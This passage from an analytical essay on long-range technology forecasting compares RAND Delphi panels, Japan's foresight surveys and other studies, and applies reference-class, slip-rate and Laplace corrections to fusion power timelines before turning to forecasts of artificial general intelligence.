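| Machine that scores above 150 on written IQ tests | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 | More than 30 years late |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983 to 2000 | At least 32 years late |
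| Correcting some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | 1990 to 2010 | About right |
| Commercial global ballistic transport | 2000 | 1985 to never | At least 26 years late |

The wait for fusion power is already at least 2.8 times as long as the panel's median forecast of 22 years. The panel also failed to see that fusion was unusually uncertain. Gordon and Helmer found that when the median was x years away, the quartiles typically fell at about two thirds of x and five thirds of x. For fusion, that pattern would put the quartiles at 15 and 37 years, and the panel's actual quartiles were 16 and 36.

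Some panels also gave a year by which they were 90 per cent confident the technology would arrive, and it was usually about 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year. For fusion, the 90 per cent year would have been about 2004.

Gordon and Helmer expected fusion to be "a source of new energy" by 2000, and Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, lists it among the study's "big misses". As with Bhabha's forecast, a generous scorer could count JET's 1991 result as a hit.

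The space panel did better on ballistic transport, because at least a quarter of its answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer left that doubt out of their sketch of the world in 2000, writing that such transport "will have been instituted". Newspapers had similarly left out Cockcroft's range for fusion.

### Whether a panel beats its members

A planner who uses a panel's median date will do at least as well as a randomly chosen panel member at least half the time. If the event happens after the median date, everyone who gave that date or an earlier one did no better than the median, and they make up at least half the panel. The same holds in reverse if the event happens before the median date.

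That helps little when most of the group is wrong in the same direction, because errors cancel out only if some people err the other way. About three quarters of the fusion answers were 2000 or earlier, and all of those were too early.

Showing people one another's answers reduced disagreement. On repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original width. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that accuracy also improved from round to round wherever RAND could check it. But those experiments relied on facts that researchers could readily verify. Nobody can check a forecast date for fusion in the same way, and agreement alone adds no information about how plasma behaves.

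The panel's fusion date was not clearly better than those of individual forecasters. Its overrun ratio so far is lower than Bhabha's 3.5 but higher than the 1.9 for the middle of Rose's range. Rose was forecasting within one field, whereas RAND's science panel had to predict dates for everything from contraceptives to the control of gravity. Gordon and Helmer admitted that less informed answers had diluted those of the real experts.

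Expertise helps more on some questions than on others. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored political forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

RAND's population panel was less accurate than a simple extrapolation would have been. Its median forecast for 2000 was 5.1 billion people, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the early 1960s, and extending that rate to 2000 gives 6.4 billion. The panel expected birth rates to fall sooner than they did. Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panel thought the world might have 8 billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

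### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest series of Delphi surveys. About every five years since 1971, it has asked experts, in two rounds, when hundreds of developments will happen over roughly the next three decades. The first five surveys covered 4,320 topics in total, some of them repeated, and each drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 replies. In 2009, twelve specialist panels judged whether each topic had come true fully, partly or not at all.

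*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70 per cent of the predicted developments had come true at least in part. Yokoo works for NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, and considers this a sign that the surveys are reasonably reliable. But the panels didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A development that arrived 15 years late therefore counted the same as one that arrived on time.

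The 70 per cent also depends heavily on counting partial successes. The table shows how each survey's topics stood about 20 years later, using figures from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a study by Japan's Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所).

| Survey | Fully came true | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
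| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Full successes fell by almost two thirds between the first survey and the fifth, while the combined share of full and partial successes rose from 64 to 68 per cent. Experts didn't necessarily get worse, because later surveys had more topics about whether a technology would come into widespread use, which is hard to judge with a yes or no. The surveys also looked 30 years ahead, so some topics weren't due yet.

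Assessors could be very generous in judging that a forecast had partly come true. One 1992 topic was that humanity would help to balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016, by using natural energy and producing less waste heat. Assessors decided that this had partly come true by the end of 2009.

未来工学研究所's more recent *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) found that about 70 per cent of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys had come true at least in part, almost the same overall figure as the earlier check. The topics included 147 that earlier assessors had marked as failures. The institute's staff looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, asked experts about the unclear cases and then had specialists review the results. Again, a vaguely defined topic could count as a partial success if something like it had happened.

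Yokoo gives no separate results for fusion or fast aircraft, but forecasts in their fields, energy and transport, did badly. Yokoo also lists several topics that appeared in more than one survey with the same or nearly the same wording, so their slip rates can be calculated.

| Topic | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Slip rate | Status in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National emergency medical network | 1986 (made in 1971) | 1990 (made in 1977) | 0.7 | Largely achieved |
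| Traffic control across large cities | 1983 (made in 1971) | 1996 (made in 1977) | 2.2 | Not achieved |
| Preventing the spread of cancer in the body | 1993 (made in 1977) | 2007 or 2011 (made in 1992) | 0.9 to 1.2 | Not achieved |
| Large amorphous silicon solar cells above 20% efficiency | 1998 (made in 1987) | 2004 (made in 1992) | 1.2 | Not achieved |

Over 15 years, the forecast date for stopping the spread of cancer slipped by about one year per year. The fusion forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected slipped at a similar rate, 0.95 years per year, so fusion isn't the only technology whose expected date has kept receding. But Yokoo chose the last three topics as examples of failure, so they aren't evidence of how common such slippage is. The forecast date for the medical network also slipped, by four years over a six-year period, yet Japan largely built the network.

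### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. About 45 of them came true, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

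Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with it in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. Muehlhauser notes that if they meant 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they were extremely overconfident. Their wording is less definite, but even if "a great likelihood" meant only 70 per cent, about 70 of the hundred should have come true.

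The book put fusion and rocket travel on a separate list of less likely possibilities, so it handled them better than RAND's panels did, despite its poor overall score. Its main list included supersonic airliners, but only within an item on new aircraft that also covered giant jets and vertical take-off, so that item might have counted as a hit because of the 747 alone.

### Why the scores disagree

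Part of the gap between the Japanese surveys' 70 per cent and Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent comes from how partial successes are scored. If each one counts as half a success, the five Japanese surveys score between 39 and 53 per cent after 20 years, which is similar to Kahn and Wiener's result.

Scorers also differ on whether a forecast has to get the date right. Gordon counts automatic translation among the RAND forecasts that were "on target". Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of their median dates, and automatic translation comes between items dated 1971 and 1975, but useful translation software didn't reach the general public until decades later. X-ray lasers, which Gordon also counts as a hit, come between items dated 1983 and 1986, and researchers at Livermore demonstrated one in 1984. Gordon gives both forecasts the same credit, although only the one for X-ray lasers would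 have helped a planner.

Ignoring dates when scoring also makes forecasts look more accurate as time passes. RAND's forecast of fusion power for 1986 will change from a miss to a hit on the day a fusion plant opens. Under this rule, a forecast counts as wrong only if the technology is never built.

Vague wording gives scorers still more freedom. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of RAND's forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. As the internet grew, it could have met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps most of the questions in their RAND study were ambiguous.

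Scores also depend on which forecasts were published. RAND's weapons panel suggested 58 systems, but Gordon and Helmer dropped 26 of them because most members thought them unlikely or ineffective. They also stopped pursuing some less important questions on which the first answers differed widely. A score for the published items therefore leaves out some of the questions the experts knew least about.

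The larger studies of forecast accuracy disagree widely. Fye and colleagues (2013) concluded that long-term technology forecasts had done worse than random guesses. Kott and Perconti (2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high.

Muehlhauser finds the comparison with random guessing unconvincing. The comparison works for a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, where a random guesser has a one-in-three chance of being right. A forecast such as "fusion power by 1986" has no fixed set of answers, so researchers have to decide how a random guesser would behave.

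Muehlhauser also asked the team behind the Fye study for a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018) did this using a method registered in advance. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources Mullins found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

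Muehlhauser concluded in 2019 that these studies provide very little evidence about whether long-range forecasting works. The forecasts were vaguely worded, baselines were missing, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. They also had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody had firm plans to check their forecasts.

This criticism is fair for most of the literature, but RAND's panels did give probabilities and Japan's assessors do check past forecasts, though neither programme did both. Japan's assessors already have the predicted years, so recording even approximately when each technology arrived would make their surveys far more informative.

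Muehlhauser's argument is also stronger against overall success rates than against individual misses. Researchers may never agree on whether 45 or 70 per cent of long-range forecasts come true, but the predicted date of 1986 for commercial fusion was wrong under any reasonable definition of a commercial plant.

### Which fields did well

The studies agree much more on which fields were forecast well than on how accurate forecasts were overall. Albright (2002) had a panel judge Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations and found that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had come true, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to steady, long-lasting trends in the underlying technology, such as falling computing costs. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate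 than those about technologies with physical effects. In Japan, a high share of information technology forecasts were full successes.

Fusion plants and hypersonic airliners belong to the group with the weaker forecasting record. Both are large machines that have to work reliably and be cheap enough to buy. Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall, and that cost was another major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space. RAND's panels also did poorly on space, expecting a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000.

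Even computing forecasts could be far too early, as RAND's forecast of an IQ-test machine was. In biology, experts sometimes expected developments much later than they happened. Experts in Japan's 1992 survey expected 46 life-science developments after 2010, but 29 of them had happened, at least in part, by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two of the developments expected after 2010 had happened by then.

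Japanese experts answering the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from ordinary body cells in 2015. In February 1997, shortly after the survey, scientists in Scotland announced that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep. Moving the experts' date later because fusion forecasts had been too early would have made this forecast worse.

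## From an announced date to a realistic one

Moving every forecast later would have made the one for cloned livestock less accurate, so any correction has to be based on cases similar to the one being forecast. For fusion, the obvious cases to start with are other energy technologies. Several have gone from the laboratory to the grid, and their history suggests how long fusion might take even after someone has shown that it works.

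### From demonstration to wide use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, traced 13 inventions, from the car to the LED light bulb. For each, they looked for the years of the first laboratory test, the first commercial sale and wide use, which they defined as 20 per cent of the peak number in service. The median invention took 32 years to go from the first laboratory test to wide use, while the LCD television took 20 and the car took 69.

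Nuclear, wind, solar and modern gas power took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine other products. About 24 of those 43 years came before the first sale and 19 after it. Gross and colleagues don't claim to know why electricity took longer, but they point out that power stations last for decades, so utilities seldom need new ones.

The table uses their dates for fission and solar panels. For jets, it starts with the first flight of any jet aircraft and dates wide use to the decade when jets took over the main long-distance routes, which is a looser test.

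| Technology | Demonstration | First sale | Wide use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Solar panels, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Jet airliners | 1939 | 1952 | 1960s | 21 to 30 |
| Fusion | 2022 | None yet | None yet | |

The 1941 date for fission is generous, because a British committee only proposed using uranium for power that year. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. The de Havilland Comet jet began carrying passengers in 1952, but its operators grounded it in 1954 after a series of crashes, and jets didn't return to long routes in numbers until 1958. Jets still spread faster than either power source, because airlines already had the routes, airports and passengers.

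The fusion row counts from when the National Ignition Facility (NIF) passed scientific breakeven. If fusion then took as long as the median electricity technology, the first commercial plant would open in about 2046 and wide use would come in about 2065. But Gross and colleagues count from the first laboratory test, which for fusion was in the 1950s. Counting from Britain's ZETA machine in 1958, fusion has gone 68 years without a sale, compared with the 37 years solar panels needed.

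Gross and colleagues selected all 13 inventions from technologies that had succeeded. Their figure of 43 years is therefore how long a successful electricity technology takes, and a forecaster still has to allow for the chance that fusion never succeeds. Concorde, for example, had a demonstration and a first sale, but its third column would be empty.

### How fast a fleet of fusion plants could grow

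In *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy* (2019), the Dutch fusion physicist Niek Lopes Cardozo asked how quickly fusion could spread if engineers had solved every technical problem and customers wanted every plant. He started from wind and solar power, whose total output doubled about every 2.5 years at their fastest. At that pace, a thousandfold increase from 100 megawatts to 100 gigawatts would take about ten doublings, or 25 years, and 100 gigawatts would still meet only around 1 per cent of the world's energy demand. Several decades of steadier growth would have to follow.

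Fusion would struggle to keep up that pace because its plants take so long to build. Lopes Cardozo assumes about ten years for construction, licensing and start-up. If investors want to see one generation of plants working before they order the next, each generation has to be larger than the last by a factor of

2^(years to build / doubling time)

A build time of ten years and a doubling time of 2.5 years give a factor of 2⁴, or 16. Buyers would have to order 160 more plants almost as soon as the first ten started running. That would leave no time to change the design, so any poor choice of magnet in the demonstration plant would be carried into all of them.

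Lopes Cardozo therefore thinks a doubling time of six years is more realistic. If a few demonstration plants start in 2060, the date in Europe's roadmap at the time, ten doublings at that rate would take until about 2120.

Fusion could expand faster if companies could build small plants quickly. Lopes Cardozo also considers a 50-megawatt demonstration in 2030, followed by doublings every 2.5 years, which would reach 100 gigawatts in about 2058. The article leaves open whether such a plant is physically possible. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is in effect betting that it is. SPARC, its test machine, has taken more than five years to build. If power plants took six, each generation would need to be about five times larger than the last to keep that pace, which would be much easier to ask of investors than a 16-fold increase.

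Economic models can give a more optimistic timetable. In MIT's modelling of Europe, fusion grows from 2035 to 2050 as demand for electricity rises, grows again until 2070 as old wind farms wear out, and then levels off. This growth requires a plant worth copying by 2035. If that plant were the size of ARC, Commonwealth's planned 400-megawatt plant, and total capacity doubled every 2.5 years after 2035, the world would have about 26 gigawatts of fusion in 2050.

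### Why first electricity is not a commercial plant

Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so every published cost is an estimate. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) compiles estimates from 56 studies in 2018 dollars and reports 10,000 simulations for each type of plant, with construction and maintenance costs drawn from the published range. *Potential Early Markets for Fusion Energy* (Handley, Slesinski and Hsu, 2021) collects the wholesale prices that fusion would have to beat.

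| | Dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Cost: first magnetic fusion plant | 207 |
| Cost: tenth magnetic fusion plant | 115 |
| Price: Singapore | 110 |
| Price: Japan | 92 |
| Price: northern California | 61 |
| Price: United States average | 39 |

At these figures the first plant would lose money in every market listed. The tenth would fall just short of breaking even in Singapore, which is small enough for a handful of large plants to supply. Handley and colleagues conclude that fusion could find a few early buyers at about $100 but needs to reach about $50 or less to compete in most large markets. But *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) cites industry and investor estimates of $150 to $200 for the first commercial plants in the 2030s, and $60 to $100 for later ones after a great deal of learning.

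How much learning is reasonable? Economists usually assume that costs fall by a fixed fraction x each time the number of plants doubles, so that the nth plant costs

C₁ × (1 − x)^d, where n = 2^d

The studies that Böhnlein and colleagues collected imply that the construction cost of magnetic fusion plants will fall by about 19.5 per cent each time the number built doubles, from about $12,600 per kilowatt for the first plant to $6,100 for the tenth. For fission, the historical rates run from 2 to 15 per cent, and in some countries reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience. At 15 per cent, the tenth fusion plant would cost $7,300 per kilowatt, and at 2 per cent, $11,800. Böhnlein and colleagues judge the fusion studies too optimistic, and I see no good reason to expect fusion plants, which are more complicated, to get cheaper faster than fission reactors did.

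Their figures also leave out the cost of replacing worn parts, which could be large. All the energy in a fusion plant leaves the plasma through the surrounding wall, damaging it. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, base their analysis on that wall, assuming that each square metre can pass a fixed amount of energy before it fails, and that the plant then shuts down while workers replace it.

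Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wall's limit is 10 megawatt-years per square metre and replacement takes a year. At 2 megawatts per square metre, the plant runs for five years out of every six. Doubling the power wears the wall out in two and a half years, so the plant runs for five years out of every seven. Output rises by 71 per cent instead of 100, and the owner has to buy walls 71 per cent more often.

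A plant produces the same total energy over the life of each wall, however hard it runs. In this example, if the plant turns 40 per cent of the fusion energy into electricity for sale, each square metre of wall accounts for about 35,000 megawatt-hours over its life, worth $1.75 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. That income has to pay for the wall and a share of the magnets, buildings, staff and interest. Whyte and colleagues call the ratio of income to costs the economic gain, and describe a value of at least 1 as "necessary, but insufficient", because their model doesn't include every cost.

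A demonstration plant can succeed without passing any of these tests, since the National Academies set a minimum run of only three hours. Reliability matters nearly as much as the wall. In a hypothetical plant described by Handley and colleagues, power costs $33 per megawatt-hour if the plant runs 90 per cent of the time and $65 if it runs half the time. Early plants will probably break down often, as Lopes Cardozo expects, and their lenders will want a higher return for the risk.

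### The planning fallacy and reference classes

People planning a project tend to list the steps and add up the time each should take. They think of only a few of the things that might go wrong and rarely ask how long similar projects took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this mistake the planning fallacy in the late 1970s. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56.

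Kahneman had made the same mistake on a team writing a school curriculum. The team guessed that it would finish in about two years, but it took eight. One member had watched other teams do similar work and, when asked, recalled that about 40 per cent never finished and the rest took seven to ten years. He had also guessed about two years, without thinking to use what he knew.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, turned the lesson into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects past projects of the same kind, works out how far each overran its estimate, and ranks the overruns by size. The planner then decides how much risk is acceptable and adds the overrun that matches that risk to the new estimate.

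The evidence for adjusting announced forecasts is strongest in transport. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 projects and found that nine out of ten had cost more than planned. Rail projects overran by 45 per cent on average and roads by 20 per cent. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg suspects that many of the underestimates were deliberate, because a low estimate helps to get a project approved.

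Britain's transport department began using the method in 2004. For a railway or tramway, the department told planners to add 40 per cent to the cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for a four-in-five chance. An estimate of £255 million for an Edinburgh tram line became £357 million or £400 million. There is much less evidence on how accurate the corrected budgets are than on how wrong the uncorrected ones were.

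The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. In Flyvbjerg's later data, nuclear power stations overran their budgets by 120 per cent on average and solar farms by 1 per cent. Factories make millions of solar panels, while a builder may complete only a few reactors in a career. A first fusion plant looks far more like a nuclear power station than a solar farm.

Fusion has no past power plants to compare a new one with. Woodruff and colleagues report that planners of STEP, the British prototype, have therefore used a mix of fission plants, big scientific machines, space missions and transport projects. A railway may not overrun for the same reasons as a tokamak, but the alternative is to trust the engineers' first estimate. Outside experts had checked the early budget for NCSX, an American stellarator (a relative of the tokamak with a twisted shape). Its costs still climbed,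 mostly because nobody had realised how hard the parts would be to make, and the government cancelled it.

### Four corrections to one promise

Suppose a company promises at the end of 2026 that its first plant will deliver net electricity within four years, by the end of 2030. Under reference class forecasting, a forecaster would multiply the four years by the overrun ratio of similar past projects. Ten new machines, each with a promised date, can serve as a crude reference class.

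| Machine and milestone | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|
| TFTR, first plasma | 1.3 |
| Concorde, passenger service | 1.75 |
| X-59, first flight | About 2 |
| Quarterhorse, first flight | About 2 |
| NIF, breakeven | 3 |
| XB-1, first flight | About 7 |
| Lockheed Martin, prototype reactor | At least 2.4 |
| Helion, net energy gain promised in 2014 | At least 4 |
| X-30, reaching orbit | Never built |
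| Boeing 2707, passenger service | Never built |

The median ratio for the six machines that reached their milestones is 2, which turns four years into eight and gives 2034. Including the other four raises the median to at least 2.7, or about 11 years, which gives 2037. To be 80 per cent sure, a planner would need a ratio of at least 7, which gives 2054 or later. Ten hand-picked machines are a poor sample, and famous delays are easier to find than projects that finished on schedule. This method also applies the same ratio to every company, whether it has a finished prototype or only a design.

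A more specific correction uses the company's own slip rate, s, which is the number of years the date slips per year that passes. Dividing the four years by 1 − s gives the corrected wait. SPARC's breakeven date slipped at a rate of 0.5 between 2021 and 2025, which would turn four years into eight. ITER's first plasma slipped at 0.9 from 2006 to 2016, which would turn four years into 40. At Helion's long-run rate of 1, the plant never arrives. The method is too sensitive to s to be of much use, since the forecast moves from 2034 to never as s goes from 0.5 to 1, and this is worse when s comes from only two or three announcements. It also doesn't account for any problems the engineers have solved since.

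Peter Turchi's rule, that the reactor is always as many years away as the research is old, does not depend on an announced date. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) drew the rule from six decades of briefings. Serious work on controlled fusion began in about 1951, so the research is now 75 years old and the rule gives a date of 2101.

Taken literally, Turchi's rule is even more pessimistic than the old joke. Each passing year adds one year to the age of the research and one to the wait, so the implied date gets two years later and fusion never arrives. Published forecasts stopped following this pattern some time ago. In 2022, when the research was about 70 years old, the forecasts that Takeda and colleagues collected put a demonstration plant about 18 years away.

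In the letter, Turchi allows that the joke could stop being true. People used to make it about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Engineers could build and test a small thruster quickly, then try again. Turchi, who works for a company developing compact fusion, hopes that smaller, cheaper machines could make the same approach possible for fusion.

The last correction is over 200 years old. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, wanted to estimate the chance of an event from nothing but a count of past successes and failures. Let p be the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. If p is constant, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, and averaging over all of them gives 1 / (n + 1). After n years of failure, the chance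 of at least one success in the next m years is therefore

1 − (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 75 years of failure, the chance of a fusion plant in the next ten years is 1 − 76/86, or about 12 per cent. The chance within the company's four years is 1 − 76/80, or 5 per cent. It reaches one half after 76 more years, in 2102, which is almost the same date as Turchi's rule gives. The dates are close because both methods use only the time that has already passed.

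Laplace's rule gives a cautious forecast now only because fusion has failed for so long. In 1955, after four years of failure, it would have given Homi Bhabha's forecast of fusion within 20 years an 80 per cent chance. The result also depends heavily on the starting year. For most of those 75 years nobody was building a power plant, so they were not years of real attempts. If the count starts at NIF's breakeven in December 2022, there have been four years of failure, and the chance of a plant in the next ten years rises to 67 per cent.

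| Correction | Figure used | Result for a plant promised by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrun ratio | 2 to 2.7 | 2034 to 2037 |
| Slip rate | 0.5 to 0.9 | 2034 to 2066 |
| Turchi's rule | 75 years of research | 2101 |
| Laplace's rule | 75 years of failure | 5% by 2030, 12% by 2036, 50% by 2102 |

The overrun ratio is the best place to start, because it adjusts the company's own date, which reflects what the company knows about its machine, by how much other projects overran. The long waits from Turchi and Laplace are more useful as a warning that a whole field can be wrong. None of the four dates is for a commercial plant. Adding the 19 years that the median electricity technology took from first sale to wide use would put wide use of fusion in the mid-2050s at the earliest, assuming the first plant's power is cheap enough to sell.

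### The triple product

Under Turchi's and Laplace's methods, a year in which physicists doubled their best result counts the same as a year without progress. Fusion researchers do measure progress, using the triple product, which is the density of the plasma multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat.

The reason for multiplying these three is fairly simple. Fusion power rises roughly with the square of the plasma's heat, which is proportional to density times temperature, or n × T. The heat leaks away over the confinement time τ, so the loss is proportional to n × T / τ. Dividing the power by the loss gives

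n²T² / (nT / τ) = n × T × τ

Physicists usually state the product of a plasma's density, temperature and energy confinement time in kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre, where one kiloelectronvolt corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees. A tokamak at around 230 million degrees needs roughly 10²¹ of these units for breakeven and several times as many for the plasma to keep itself hot.

Between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s, tokamak teams raised the record about ten-thousandfold, doubling it roughly every two years. According to Wurzel and Hsu, the tokamak record still belongs to TFTR, the Princeton machine that set it in 1996. Anyone who extended the earlier trend that year would have expected a self-heating plasma within a few years. But the next large step required a bigger machine or one with much stronger magnets, and for decades nobody finished either. The trend had depended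 on new machines, so it could be used to predict progress only while governments kept building them.

A higher triple product also does not always mean a higher fusion gain. TFTR set the record with fuel at more than 460 million degrees, hotter than is useful, and the European machine JET achieved a higher gain the following year with a lower triple product. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories that crushes magnetised fuel, has passed a triple product of 10²¹, but its fuel was at only about 30 million degrees, far too cold to break even at that value.

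The triple product no longer works as a measure of progress at NIF. In NIF's best shots, the fuel burns so well that it blows itself apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time. The triple product therefore falls as the energy released rises. Wurzel and Hsu stopped plotting NIF's triple product after August 2021 and use fusion gain instead. Gain has limits too, as JET's last campaigns show. In 2023 JET released 69 megajoules in one pulse, a record for any fusion experiment at the time, at a gain of 0.37. It had reached 0.64 in 1997, but its operators were now practising long pulses for ITER and weren't trying to beat that figure.

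Neither number covers reactor walls, tritium supply or the price of electricity. Harvard's Belfer Center estimates that the energy from NIF's best shot, if converted to electricity, would be about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used.

The triple product is more useful for checking a company that is still far from breakeven. The British company Tokamak Energy reached 6.3 × 10¹⁸ with its ST40 machine, about 1/160 of 10²¹. At the old rate of one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take about 15 years, though a larger machine could close much of it in one step.

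General Fusion was further from its goal. In its best published compression test, the Canadian company squeezed a plasma to nearly 200 times its original density, but the fuel warmed only from about 7.0 to 7.3 million degrees. The squeeze took 139 millionths of a second, while the electrons were losing their heat in about 50. Based on Wurzel and Hsu's figures, the triple product partway through the squeeze was about 4 × 10¹⁶, some 26,000 times too low. Closing that gap would take nearly 15 doublings, or 29 years at the old rate. The company has since built a larger machine, but to power homes in the 2030s it will need a far bigger jump than tokamaks ever made between one machine and the next.

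## What the two cases imply for forecasts of AI and other transformative technologies

To correct an announced date, a forecaster has to decide which past cases the technology resembles. People disagree sharply about that choice for artificial intelligence, especially for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, predicts that AGI, like fusion, will never get any closer.

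### The argument from fusion

Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that fusion power would take 20 years. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Both men knew their subjects about as well as anyone at the time. At the end of 2026, Simon's forecast is at least 41 years late, with an overrun ratio of at least 3.

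The causes of delay in fusion could also apply to AI. Fusion physicists found unexpected heat losses once they had powerful enough machines, and AI researchers may meet a similar obstacle in models larger than today's. AI investors also have the same reasons as fusion investors to prefer early dates. If these causes do apply, an outsider should discount an AI laboratory's predicted date as heavily as a fusion company's.

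*AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, bases its claim on how well each problem is understood. Physicists know the laws that govern fusion and understand in detail what a reactor needs, yet the post estimates that a working reactor is at least 15 years away. It argues that AGI should take at least as long because nobody has an equivalent theory of general intelligence.

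Theory has been a poor guide to dates. One commenter argued that planned projects using simple technology often don't happen. Nazi Germany planned railways with a three-metre gauge, which required no major new technology, but nobody built them. Hypersonic airliners are a closer example, since nobody has built one decades after the first hypersonic flight. AI engineers, by contrast, have built very capable systems without a theory of why they work so well.

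Another commenter argued that fusion experts underestimate how long progress will take, while AI experts overestimate it. The original poster answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage's time. Some evidence supports each view.

Dates given by AI companies don't settle whether AI forecasts are slipping. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports two statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Calculating a slip rate of about 1 from these statements would be a mistake, because "as early as" gives the start of a range rather than a best guess.

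### Ninety-five predictions about AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. They used a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

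Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 forecasts as expert, and 21 of these (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the other 33 (39 per cent). Forecasters have a motive to choose such a date, because it is near enough to make their work sound relevant but too far off to embarrass anyone in mid-career if it proves wrong. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that experts do this. They found no support for a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive at about the end of their own lives.

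Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* showed that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had arrived at a date. "Expert authority" was one of eight possible methods, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*.

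Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working directly on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. They may have known more, or they may have gone into the field because they already thought AGI was near. The same uncertainty applies to forecasts by the founders of fusion companies.

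The clustering is also less striking than it looks. If forecasts were spread between 3 and 100 years so that each doubling of the wait held an equal share, 26 per cent of them (ln(25/10) / ln(100/3)) would fall between 10 and 25 years. The share among "other AI researchers" is almost exactly that, while the share among AGI researchers is clearly higher.

Only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed without success when Armstrong and Sotala wrote. Many of the forecasts were recent, but a 16 per cent failure rate doesn't show that the group as a whole was too early.

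Published predictions also overrepresent people with something exciting to say. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts a survey, published by Donald Michie in 1973, in which most respondents thought human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years. They were far more cautious than Simon, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count their whole survey as one prediction. Fusion has no such record of early caution among surveyed experts, since RAND's anonymous panel of 1964 expected fusion power in 1986.

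### Forecasts that put AI too late

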